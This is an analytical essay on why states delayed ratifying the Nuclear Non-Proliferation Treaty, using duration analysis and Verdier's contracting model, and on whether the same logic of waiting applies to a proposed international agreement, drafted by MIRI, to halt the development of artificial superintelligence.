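Statistical studies of many states can test other explanations for delay. They suggest that states with hostile neighbours joined the NPT later, states with a superpower's protection joined sooner, and legal and political obstacles at home slow states in joining many kinds of treaty. The studies can't show how many governments were waiting to learn something.

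### How duration analysis works

Comparing joining dates has two problems. India has no joining date, and leaving it out would drop one of the longest delays. Circumstances also change while a state waits. South Africa faced Cuban troops in Angola for most of its years outside the treaty, but not when it joined.

Duration analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, solves both problems. For each year, it divides the number of states that joined by the number still outside when the year began. The result, called the hazard, is the chance that a state still outside will join that year. India never joined, but it still affects the result because it is counted among the states outside every year.

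The main study of NPT membership by this method is Verdier's (2008) *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. In one version of his data, 142 countries spent a combined 1,173 years outside the treaty, and 136 of them ratified. A state still outside therefore had, on average, about a 12% chance of joining in any given year.

Verdier used the Cox model, which describes how a state's characteristics change this chance:

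h = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the chance of joining for a baseline state that has been outside for t years, x is a characteristic such as having a long-running rival, and β measures how much that characteristic matters. The method estimates β by comparing each state that joined with the states that could have joined at that time but did not.

Verdier's coefficient for a long-running rivalry is −0.53, which means that a state with such a rival was about 41% less likely to join in a given year than a similar state without one (e^(−0.53) ≈ 0.59). If a state without a rival had a constant 12% chance of joining each year, it would wait about eight years on average, and a similar state with a rival would wait about fourteen.

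### Why some states get no offer worth taking

Verdier explains late joining with a model in which the nuclear powers offer the other states a contract. Two neighbours are rivals. If only one builds a bomb, it gains z minus the building cost, c, while its neighbour loses z. If both build, each loses c. The nuclear powers offer a reward, a, to a state that joins and threaten a state that stays out with a sanction, d. A state joins if

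a ≥ z − c − d

If z is 10, c is 2 and the sanction d is 3, the reward must be at least 5, compared with 8 without the sanction. The nuclear powers also threaten to punish members that cheat, and the threatened punishment must be greater when cheating is harder to detect.

A treaty gives every member the same reward, so some states get more than they needed to join. Separate deals avoid this, but each one takes effort to negotiate. Suppose the first of twelve states would join for a reward of 1, the second for 2, and so on up to 12. Negotiating each deal takes effort worth 4.5, and the nuclear powers value each state's membership at 15.

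The nuclear powers' best plan is a treaty with a reward of 5, which brings in five states. Raising the reward to 6 would attract a sixth state but cost an extra 11, because the five members would each get 1 more. A side deal with the sixth state costs only 10.5. Side deals remain worthwhile up to the tenth state, which costs 14.5. The eleventh would cost 15.5, so they leave it and the twelfth outside, and may punish them for staying out.

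Verdier's examples of states that needed only the treaty include Mexico, Senegal and Morocco. He thinks allies such as South Korea also needed security guarantees or threats. In his view, India, Israel and Pakistan would have been too difficult to bring in, as would Argentina, Brazil and South Africa for more than twenty years.

In Verdier's model, every state already knows how strong each rivalry is and what a bomb costs. No state has anything to learn by waiting, yet some still stay out. Evidence that states with dangerous neighbours join late therefore fits Verdier's theory as well as it fits the theory that states delay to keep their options open.

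### What Verdier found

Verdier tested the model on up to 157 countries in the years up to 2002. He left out the five nuclear-weapon states, so his results do not cover France or China. He measured each state's history of conflict with its neighbours, its protection by the United States or the Soviet Union, its American aid, its wealth and its population.

| Characteristic | Change in the yearly chance of ratifying |
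|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry | −41% |
| Formal defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Member of the Rio Pact, the 1947 defence treaty between the United States and Latin American states | −57% |
| Income per person well above average* | −35% |
| Population well above average* | −23% |
| American aid per person well above average* | +4% |
| Years from 1991 to 2002 | +131% |

*One standard deviation above the mean.

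A superpower's protection almost exactly offsets a rivalry (0.59 × 1.71 ≈ 1). This supports Verdier's view that guarantees brought in states that the treaty alone would not have attracted. But protected states could still take years to join, as Japan, West Germany and Italy did.

Verdier reads the results for income and population as signs that rich and large countries could more easily afford a bomb. However, rich countries also had more civilian nuclear plants, and inspections of those plants were the main worry in Tokyo and Bonn. His figures can't show whether countries delayed to keep a bomb option or to protect their nuclear industry.

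The Latin American result is also hard to explain. With the effects of the guarantee and the Rio Pact combined, a Latin American ally of the United States was about 26% less likely to join each year than a state with no protection. Verdier suggests only that the region has a love-hate relationship with Washington. Another possible reason is the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which already offered these states a way to renounce nuclear weapons.

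Verdier found no sign that growing membership sped up later decisions. It should have if many governments had been waiting, as Switzerland did, to see whether others joined. A state was about 50% more likely to join if all its neighbours had ratified, though this result is less certain statistically. Governments probably cared more about whether a rival had joined than about how many states had.

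The Cox model is poorly suited to testing influences such as total membership or the end of the Cold War, which are the same for all states in a given year and so can't explain why one joined that year and another didn't. Verdier's estimates for them probably depend on states that became independent after 1968, which reached the same length of delay in later years than older states did. Former Soviet republics joined soon after independence, which may exaggerate how much the 1990s encouraged states that had been delaying to join.

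### Did weaker sanctions slow the treaty down?

In a separate test, Verdier found that states were half as likely to ratify in any year from 1977 to 1991 as in the years before and after. He blames the nuclear suppliers, who did not meet as a group for thirteen years and disagreed about what to sell. The United States also exempted India from sanctions under President Carter and kept up military aid to Pakistan until 1990. Staying outside the treaty had become less of a disadvantage, so fewer states joined, as the theory of waiting predicts.

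Part of the slump may have occurred because the most willing states joined first. Suppose 100 willing states each have a 30% chance of joining every year and 50 reluctant states each have a 2% chance. In the first year, about 21% of the states join. After ten years, hardly any willing states are left outside, and the annual rate among the remaining states is about 4%, although no state has changed its mind and no sanction has weakened. The most willing states had probably joined by 1977, so some slowdown was likely whatever the suppliers did.

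Before Verdier, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied the timing of membership in their 2004 working paper *Leaders and Laggards*. According to O'Mahoney, they considered many economic, security and political motives and how these interact. For example, a dangerous neighbourhood may matter less to a state with a defence pact, and industrial development may matter more in a state that needs a lot of energy. Verdier's model does not test such interactions, and assumes that a guarantee raises the chance of joining by the same proportion in a safe state as in a threatened one.

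O'Mahoney criticises this literature for assuming that the pressure came from the superpowers and that their wishes stayed constant. He lists Verdier, and Way and Sasikumar, among the scholars who credited Washington with South Korea's ratification, but he attributes the ratification to Canada's threat over a reactor. A data set that records American aid but not Canadian reactor sales would miss that cause, even if it dated the ratification correctly.

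### Would members have gone without the bomb anyway?

A state that would never have built a bomb gives up nothing by joining, so a wish to keep the option can't explain its delay. Whether the treaty restrains its members is therefore relevant to why they waited.

Researchers disagree about whether members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) proliferate less. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's summary of 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

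Willing states may both join a treaty and behave well, which makes the treaty's own effect hard to measure. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined a similar problem with the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII, under which states promise not to restrict certain payments abroad. Unobserved factors that led states to accept the article also made them more likely to comply. Ignoring those factors considerably exaggerated the effect of the promise.

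Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to allow for this problem in their 2016 study of the NPT and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If they are right, some states did give up a real option by joining. Their result doesn't show which states did, and it depends on how well the method accounts for motives that governments kept secret.

There is better evidence that governments learn about the treaty after they join. In *Research*, a summary of his own work, Kaplow reports that between 1968 and 2010, members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations recently. States outside the treaty did not respond to violations in the same way. In 1991 inspectors exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, yet the number of states joining rose. The discovery may have helped the treaty, since it led governments to strengthen inspections.

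### Delay at home

States delay some treaties because other business comes first. Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse argue that treaties use up Senate time and political capital that an American president could spend on other things. If they are right, a treaty may stall even if few senators oppose it. A president with a friendly Senate may have good reason to put off a minor treaty, because that is when he can pass the domestic laws he cares about most.

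Investment treaties are a useful comparison because they don't require a state to give up a weapons programme. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) measured the time from signature to ratification by both countries for more than 2,500 agreements in which pairs of countries promise to protect each other's investors. Both countries had ratified about half of the treaties within two years, but at the end of 2005 more than 600, a quarter of all those signed, were still not in force.

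Haftel and Thompson found that tougher legal requirements, such as a vote in two chambers or a large majority, delayed ratification. Political constraints on a leader also caused delay, but only under some conditions. Countries with open and predictable politics ratified sooner, as did governments better able to foresee obstacles. American negotiators told them that failure to ratify usually came as a surprise.

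A leader who expects to lose a ratification vote may never sign the treaty, so delays between signature and ratification mainly reflect obstacles that leaders failed to foresee or chose to risk. Studies that look only at signatories will therefore underestimate how often domestic politics keeps states out of treaties.

States also delay ratifying arms control treaties. At a research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues wrote *Signed but Not Sealed*, which analysed 128 agreements in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They found that 28% of signatories had not ratified the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, compared with 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales. More recent UN figures put the share for the nuclear ban at about 22%.

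Andersson Sundén and colleagues then tested whether a treaty's design explained these gaps. They counted each treaty's verification mechanisms and recorded whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was between two states or many. None of these features had a statistically significant link with the share that never ratified. Treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the relationship was weak.

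The finding weakens the case that strict inspections slow ratification, but doesn't rule it out. Counting mechanisms is a crude way to measure intrusiveness, and a government that dislikes inspections may not sign at all. India, for example, never signed the NPT, so it does not appear in the treaty's ratification gap. The measure also does not record how long a state took to ratify, so Japan would count as a success despite its six-year wait.

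Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the most likely cause of delay, but they base this on earlier research and cases rather than their own data. Their main example is the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, and in 2019 President Trump withdrew the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which the country had never ratified.

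A leader's politics may also affect how quickly a state ratifies. Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, studied treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General since 1945 and found that countries with left-wing leaders generally ratified faster. The NPT is deposited with three governments instead, so the result bears on it only indirectly.

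Obstacles at home can explain only a small part of the longest delays. The fourteen months between Mitterrand's announcement and France's accession were about 5% of its time outside the treaty. Brazil's leaders took decades to decide to join, but its Congress acted fairly quickly once the president asked it to. Legislative delay is a more plausible explanation for states that signed early and ratified late, such as Colombia.

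### How to tell the reasons apart

A table of dates cannot show whether a government delayed after signing because it was waiting for information or because it neglected the treaty. Japan's entry would be the same if it had taken six years because its parliament was busy.

The sample is also smaller than it seems. Only about 190 states have faced the choice, nearly all joined once and never left, and many acted together or under pressure from the same patron. The five Euratom members that ratified together in May 1975 count as five ratifications but were close to a single decision. Verdier corrected his margins of error for repeated observations of the same country, but not for countries that decided together, so his results are probably less certain than those margins suggest.

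*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog 2025) groups existing explanations into five kinds: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on joining, and domestic politics. Herzog thinks that several can operate at once and that researchers have yet to settle which matter most. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what changed just before a state joined and how it handled other treaties.

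| Reason for delay | What should happen just before the state joins | How it should treat other treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to learn | It gets the answer to a particular question | Quickly, if they raise no similar question |
| Keeping a programme | The programme loses value, or staying outside costs more | Quickly, if they leave the programme alone |
| Bargaining | Members make a concession | Slowly, wherever members need it |
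| Obstacles at home | An election, a new majority or free time in parliament | Slowly, whatever their subject |

China fits the pattern of a state protecting a weapons programme, since it joined nuclear agreements that did not limit its arsenal and avoided those that did. Haftel and Thompson report that Japan had ratified all fifteen of its investment treaties, so the reason for its slowness over the NPT was probably specific to that treaty. They also report that Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s and ratified none, which suggests a more general reluctance to be bound, although its Congress did approve the NPT in that period.

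The IAEA's model inspection agreement of 1971 would make a good statistical test of whether governments delayed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in order to learn more. It settled what inspections would involve, which mattered a great deal to countries with large civilian nuclear industries and hardly at all to the rest. If governments had been waiting to learn this, countries with such industries should have become more likely to ratify after 1971, while other countries should have remained about as likely as before. The test would have to stop before India's nuclear explosion in May 1974, because nuclear suppliers then put pressure on the same countries. That leaves only about three years of data, and Japan, West Germany and Italy all ratified later.

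## Does waiting pay more or less for AI than for nuclear weapons?

If a government leads in AI, believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and expects its main rival to join an agreement too, waiting is probably less valuable for AI than for nuclear weapons. If it thinks the danger is slight, waiting is more valuable, because it would give up more by joining than most late entrants to the NPT did. The danger hardly affects the decision for most other states, since their joining would do little to reduce it.

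No treaty halts frontier AI development, so the comparison has to use a proposed one. Probably the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its fifteen draft articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used to train new models, monitor AI chips and ban some research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

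### How fast news arrives

News about what AI can do arrives quickly. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using tasks that models complete in 80% of attempts. Japan, by comparison, took almost four years to learn how the IAEA would inspect its nuclear plants.

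In the earlier example, waiting one period was worth 13 more than joining now, and at 4% interest that period would last about two years and eight months. If the state learned the answer in six months instead, the advantage of waiting would rise only slightly, to about 15.

For waiting to help, the new information must also bear on the decision. A government deciding whether to halt frontier AI needs to know whether more powerful systems would be dangerous, but METR's tasks measure only what current systems can do. Even current abilities are getting harder to measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

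Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a warning may come too late. In its notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the agreement, MIRI advises against small steps that only preserve the option of halting later, and doubts that the situation will get much clearer in time. If that is right, waiting for information about the danger has little value, because a government may not get it before a catastrophe.

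### What a state gives up, and how long it keeps its value

A state that joined the NPT gave up the bomb but could keep nuclear power. AI's benefits are harder to separate from its dangers because, as Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a more powerful system is generally also more dangerous. Large private companies build most AI, and their home governments would have to restrain them.

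Scher also compares the market for CFCs, worth about $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, which was worth about $4 trillion in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a company's market value reflects many years of expected profits, but AI is clearly a far larger business.

The advantage of waiting over joining now depends heavily on the technology's expected benefits. Suppose the programme in the example might prove to be worth 1,000 instead of 100, with the same 0.4 chance. Its average value rises to 406, so joining now for benefits of 60 loses 346. Waiting is still worth 27, because the state joins later only if the programme proves to be worth 10. Waiting therefore beats joining now by 373 instead of 13. A government that expects AI to transform its economy may see the choice this way.

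The draft agreement reduces what members give up by letting them keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, for example for medicine or driverless cars. A country with no frontier developer would give up very little by joining at present. Like Ireland in 1968, it has no programme to protect by waiting.

A nuclear programme can keep its value for decades. France's 1960 test still qualified it as a nuclear-weapon state when it joined the NPT 32 years later. A lead in AI lasts much less time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without making others do the same, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates, and the gaps may have changed since.

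A short lead can still be valuable. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer six months ahead has a model that can handle tasks nearly three times as long as its rivals' models can. But a state that pauses alone soon loses this lead and can't recover it by leaving the agreement. Joining alone is therefore nearly irreversible for the leader, which is a reason to wait. The leader loses much less if its rivals pause at the same time.

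### Checking compliance

Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count nuclear material. Frontier developers need thousands of chips, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much as an average American home.

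But a state with many chips could break the limit very quickly. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long different numbers of chips would take to reach that limit and how hard those chips would be for others to find.

| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Time to reach the training limit | How hard to find |
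|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

South Africa took about eight years to go from announcing its enrichment method to producing its first bomb-grade uranium. A member of the AI agreement that had a large data centre could break the limit in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to watch the chips continuously. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. A research ban would be even harder to check, and they call this one of the plan's weak points.

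A government could reasonably wait for better ways to check compliance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to report securely on their own use are two to five years away. But they also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would mean a factor of 9 to 243 over that wait. At that rate, in a little over four years sixteen chips could do in a week what now takes them two years.

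A state that waits may therefore find that no agreement can still be checked. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a state should wait until the benefit of joining is 2 times what it gives up if volatility is 20%, and 3.7 times if volatility is 40%. A 20% chance each year that an agreement becomes impossible to check would lower the 3.7 to about 1.8. These inputs are guesses, but the risk of losing the option could outweigh even a large increase in uncertainty.

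### Adding a loss that joining would reduce

A nuclear arsenal mainly threatens its owner's rivals, but a superintelligence that its makers could not control would harm its makers and uninvolved countries as well. Scher calls this self-destructive quality a key difference from nuclear weapons. A state therefore has to consider the danger to itself from its own programme.

To add this danger to the earlier example, suppose that a catastrophe would cause the state a loss of 30 in today's value. Its probability is q if the state waits and q(1 − p) if the state joins now, where p is the share of the risk that joining removes. Joining now therefore reduces the expected loss by 30qp. Without this danger, waiting was worth 13 more, so the state should join now only if 30qp exceeds 13, or qp exceeds about 0.43.

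A loss of 30 is therefore rarely enough to justify joining at once. Even if joining removed the whole risk, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 43%. If the loss is 300, qp need only exceed 0.043. The table shows how likely the catastrophe must be before the state should join at once.

| Share of the risk that joining removes | Loss of 30 | Loss of 300 | Loss of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
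| 100% | 43% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 87% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 10% | Never | 43% | 4.3% |
| 1% | Never | Never | 43% |

Experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But q is the chance of catastrophe during the waiting period alone. If a government spread a 10% risk evenly over four such periods (about eleven years), q would be 2.5%. A state whose joining removed half the risk should join now only if the loss exceeded about 1,000.

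Human extinction would surely be a larger loss than that. But when the loss is almost unlimited, the result depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, and the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution. Governments are unlikely to accept that reasoning. They are more likely to act if they come to believe that the risk is substantial and fairly near.

### Why the United States and China differ from a small state

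How much of the risk the United States or China could remove by joining depends on what the other does. Suppose the loss would be 300 and the chance of it is 10%, so the expected loss is 30. If one joins while the other keeps building, its restraint might remove only 10% of the risk, which is worth 3. If the other joins too, its restraint might remove 80%, which is worth 24. Joining is better than waiting only if it is worth more than 13, so each should join if the other does and wait if the other waits.

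This differs from the free-riding example with twenty countries, where each country did better by staying out once enough others had joined. Here neither the United States nor China gains by staying out when the other joins, because the danger would remain. But each could wait indefinitely for the other to join first, so they would probably have to join together. The MIRI draft reflects this by starting its Executive Council with only these two members and requiring both to approve any active decision.

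Joining could even increase the risk. A government may believe that its own developers are more careful than its rival's, and that pausing alone would give the lead to the less careful side. MIRI accepts that this could happen if only some states joined. If one state's pause raised the risk by a fifth, the expected loss in the example would rise by 6, and waiting would be worth 19 more than joining. Leaders in either country could use this argument, which is hard to disprove, to justify staying out.

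A small state with no frontier developer and few chips would suffer as badly as anyone from a catastrophe, but its joining might remove only a thousandth of the risk. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the loss would have to exceed 130,000 for the danger alone to outweigh the 13. But such a state also has little to learn by waiting, because it has no programme to give up. It will probably decide for ordinary reasons, such as whether membership brings chips or avoids sanctions.

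MIRI expects small countries to hesitate mainly because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies. It suggests that wealthier members share the cost. Under the 2025 draft, only members of the Executive Council pay for the coalition's regular budget, which would partly remove this obstacle.

The Netherlands and Taiwan don't have leading AI models, but they control steps in chipmaking that nobody else can easily replace, so each could remove a large share of the risk by restricting exports. Taiwan has an unusual status, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the agreement without formally joining, as it does with the NPT.

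### Learning by waiting and learning by building

In the example, a state that waits only watches until the news arrives. In practice, a state with leading AI developers usually keeps building while it stays outside an agreement. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates two ways of learning about a new technology. People can learn by doing, scaling it up and seeing what happens, but this risks an irreversible step. They can also learn by waiting, because some effects become clear with time even if the scale stays the same, but this delays any benefits.

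In the model, a firm decides in each period whether to scale up a technology that may prove good or bad for society, and by how much. It can never scale back down. The firm takes more risk than society would like, either because it captures an outsized share of the gains or because it ignores some of the harm. A regulator can tax or cap the technology but does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

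Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself. If the firm goes more slowly, society benefits too, because whatever makes a risk-loving firm cautious would worry society even more. They also show that, under some further conditions, this is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later.

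States have no regulator over them, so the result does not apply directly to treaties. The distinction is still useful because a state outside an AI agreement may not be keeping its options open. South Africa built nuclear bombs outside the NPT but could still dismantle them and join. AI developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A state that keeps building can still join later, but by then it may be impossible to remove the dangerous system from the world.

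A state could stay outside an AI treaty and follow its limits anyway, as France did in 1968 when it promised to behave like an NPT member. It would then learn by waiting, without the risks of building the restricted AI systems. But rivals would have little reason to trust such a promise without inspections, and the state's own companies would press to catch up.

Building AI teaches people things they couldn't learn otherwise. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, partly because people have learned a great deal from continued scaling about the technology's promise and dangers. But their model implies that a slower pace has value, since it preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives. They add that it can allow time for safety research and new laws.

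Scher and colleagues put more weight on stopping early. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people run it as well as who can train a new one, which requires more intrusive inspection. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models could not yet greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so these figures are uncertain.

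### How the MIRI draft would affect waiting

The draft's limits most restrict the countries leading in AI. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already used about three times that much. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing. Within 120 days, members must move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. A country whose developers have never approached the limit gives up only the chance to do so later.

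| Term | NPT | MIRI draft | Effect on the value of waiting under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Only states that tested before 1967 keep their weapons | Members can keep using models trained before the agreement takes effect | Rewards building quickly before it starts |
| Sales to non-members | Allowed if safeguards cover the items | Refused by default for AI chips and the machines that make them | Lowers it |
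| Force against non-members | No provision | Allowed as a last resort | Lowers it for states that keep building |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and removal or disabling of large chip clusters | Raises it |
| Changes to the terms | Need a majority of parties, including all nuclear-weapon states | Need only the agreement of the Executive Council | Raises it for states without a seat |

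None of these terms works quite like the NPT's 1967 date. The closest is the rule on existing models, which would let members keep using models trained before the agreement took effect and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's main limit. Scher and colleagues would allow their continued use partly because many had published weights, so nobody could stop people from running them.

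The draft's cutoff date lies in the future, unlike the NPT's, so every developer has a reason to train the largest model it can before negotiators finish. An earlier date would remove this incentive, but it would be hard to enforce against models that people had already copied. It would also repeat the NPT's problem with India, which found joining less attractive as its nuclear programme grew. The draft appears to have no separate rule for models that a state trains after the agreement begins but before it joins. If the state could keep those models, it would gain by waiting.

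The special position of the United States and China comes from their power rather than from anything they built by a set date, so neither would lose its seat by waiting. In the sister version, MIRI reserves five of the Executive Council's fifteen seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other members elect the remaining ten. Under either version, a country such as India or Japan might hold out for a permanent seat. Such bargaining is more likely to work than under the NPT because the draft's terms are easier to change.

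The draft has no article on how states join or how many must join before it takes effect. Without these rules, a government can't tell whether its decision could start or delay the agreement, so it can't judge whether to wait. Negotiators could require both the United States and China to ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so that neither had to pause alone. If they named many more states, as the nuclear test ban did, any one of them could block the agreement.

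The ban on chip sales would hurt a state outside the treaty more each year, because chips last only a few years and the state would gradually lose the computing power it already had. MIRI also suggests that members block imports of AI services from countries that stay out. These measures would work well against most states but poorly against the United States, which designs most of the world's AI chips, or China, which already makes some of its own.

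Members could also use force, which is riskier. After measures such as sanctions, they could sabotage or destroy the data centres of any state, member or not, that seemed to be building superintelligence. The threat would apply only to states that seemed to be building it, so it would deter dangerous work more than delay in joining. But an attack could start a war, especially if the target had nuclear weapons, and governments might stay out of an agreement that appeared to approve such attacks.

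The draft's withdrawal terms encourage waiting. In the worked example, a state that joined and then regretted it would lose 40 by staying in, so it would leave only if it would lose less by leaving. A departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. It would almost certainly lose more than 40 by leaving, so joining would be permanent in practice, and a hesitant state would wait unless it would lose more than 13 by delaying.

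Scher and colleagues have a good reason for strict exit terms, since one country's departure could set off a race. They also propose reaching the agreement gradually. The United States and China would start with hotlines and shared information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. States could learn how inspections worked before giving up much, but they could also stop at the easy stages while AI keeps advancing.

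The draft has no end date, but its Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years and could adjust the limits at any time. The technical body's director could also tighten them immediately for thirty days. These adjustable limits resemble an adaptive speed limit, though the draft's research bans aim at a halt. A member state without a Council seat could suggest amendments but not vote on them, so by joining it would accept limits that others could tighten.

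### Is the nuclear comparison fair?

Critics can object that governments in 1968 knew what a nuclear bomb did, since two had destroyed cities, but were unsure about their rivals, the inspectors and the treaty's future. With AI, governments are unsure about the technology itself, and many doubt that it is dangerous at all. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues mention that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The statement shows wide concern, but few governments will give up a valuable industry because of it.

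The difference in speed also limits what can be learned from the nuclear record. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double about nineteen times in the roughly six years Japan took to ratify the NPT, though such a trend is unlikely to last that long. The record is probably a better guide to why governments delay than to how long they can safely do so.

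The NPT also survived when a few states built bombs outside it. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If so, an AI agreement as successful as the NPT could still fail. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling the chip supply could detect and disrupt a secret project even if some states stayed out. This is plausible for a few years, but it depends on the supply chain staying concentrated and on training continuing to need many chips.

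Scher uses the analogy only to show that governments have restrained technologies before, citing nuclear, chemical and ozone agreements. He warns that doing the same for AI would not be easy, and notes that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are widely seen as dangerous, while AI is not yet.

The most important disagreement is over whether a superintelligence would harm its own builder. If it would, the loss in the extended example falls on both the United States and China wherever the system appears, and each has a selfish reason to join the treaty once the other does. If a government instead expects to control the system and use it against its rivals, AI is more like nuclear weapons, but with higher stakes. That government would see the catastrophe as mainly someone else's loss and, like China in the 1960s, would want the weapon before it considered the treaty.

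## Which AI agreements have states put off so far, and why?

No binding treaty limits frontier AI, so no government has yet had to choose between joining one and waiting. The evidence on delay comes from weaker or narrower efforts, namely nonbinding declarations, talks on autonomous weapons, a European human rights convention, and a dialogue between the United States and China. Japan and France delayed joining the NPT after it was finished, whereas governments that dislike limits on AI have mostly delayed writing a treaty.

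### Declarations that bind nobody

In February 2026 officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss how armed forces should use AI. A proposed twenty-point declaration called for human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), 35 countries signed, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but the United States and China did not.

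Capacity reports no explanation from either government. Delegates from other countries cited uncertainty about the transatlantic alliance and reluctance to weaken their competitive edge. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want to promote responsible use but fear falling behind their rivals.

A prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, may explain why governments resist limits on weapons. It explains less well why some held back from signing the A Coruña declaration, because the declaration set no limit on what a state could build. A signatory could also drop it without breaking any law, so a government had almost nothing to gain by waiting.

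The United States had endorsed a similar text at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, under President Biden, so its refusal in 2026 probably reflects the Trump administration's dislike of international rules. The administration had already declined to sign a broader declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. China and India signed that declaration, but Britain declined, saying that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

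The same split appeared at the UN in September 2026. On the 21st, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

### Autonomous weapons at Geneva

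The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, come closer to being a treaty negotiation. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons was broad before the parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. That month, fifty states led by Ireland, including France and Germany, asked for a firm mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post relaying a Guardian report. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of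 that year.

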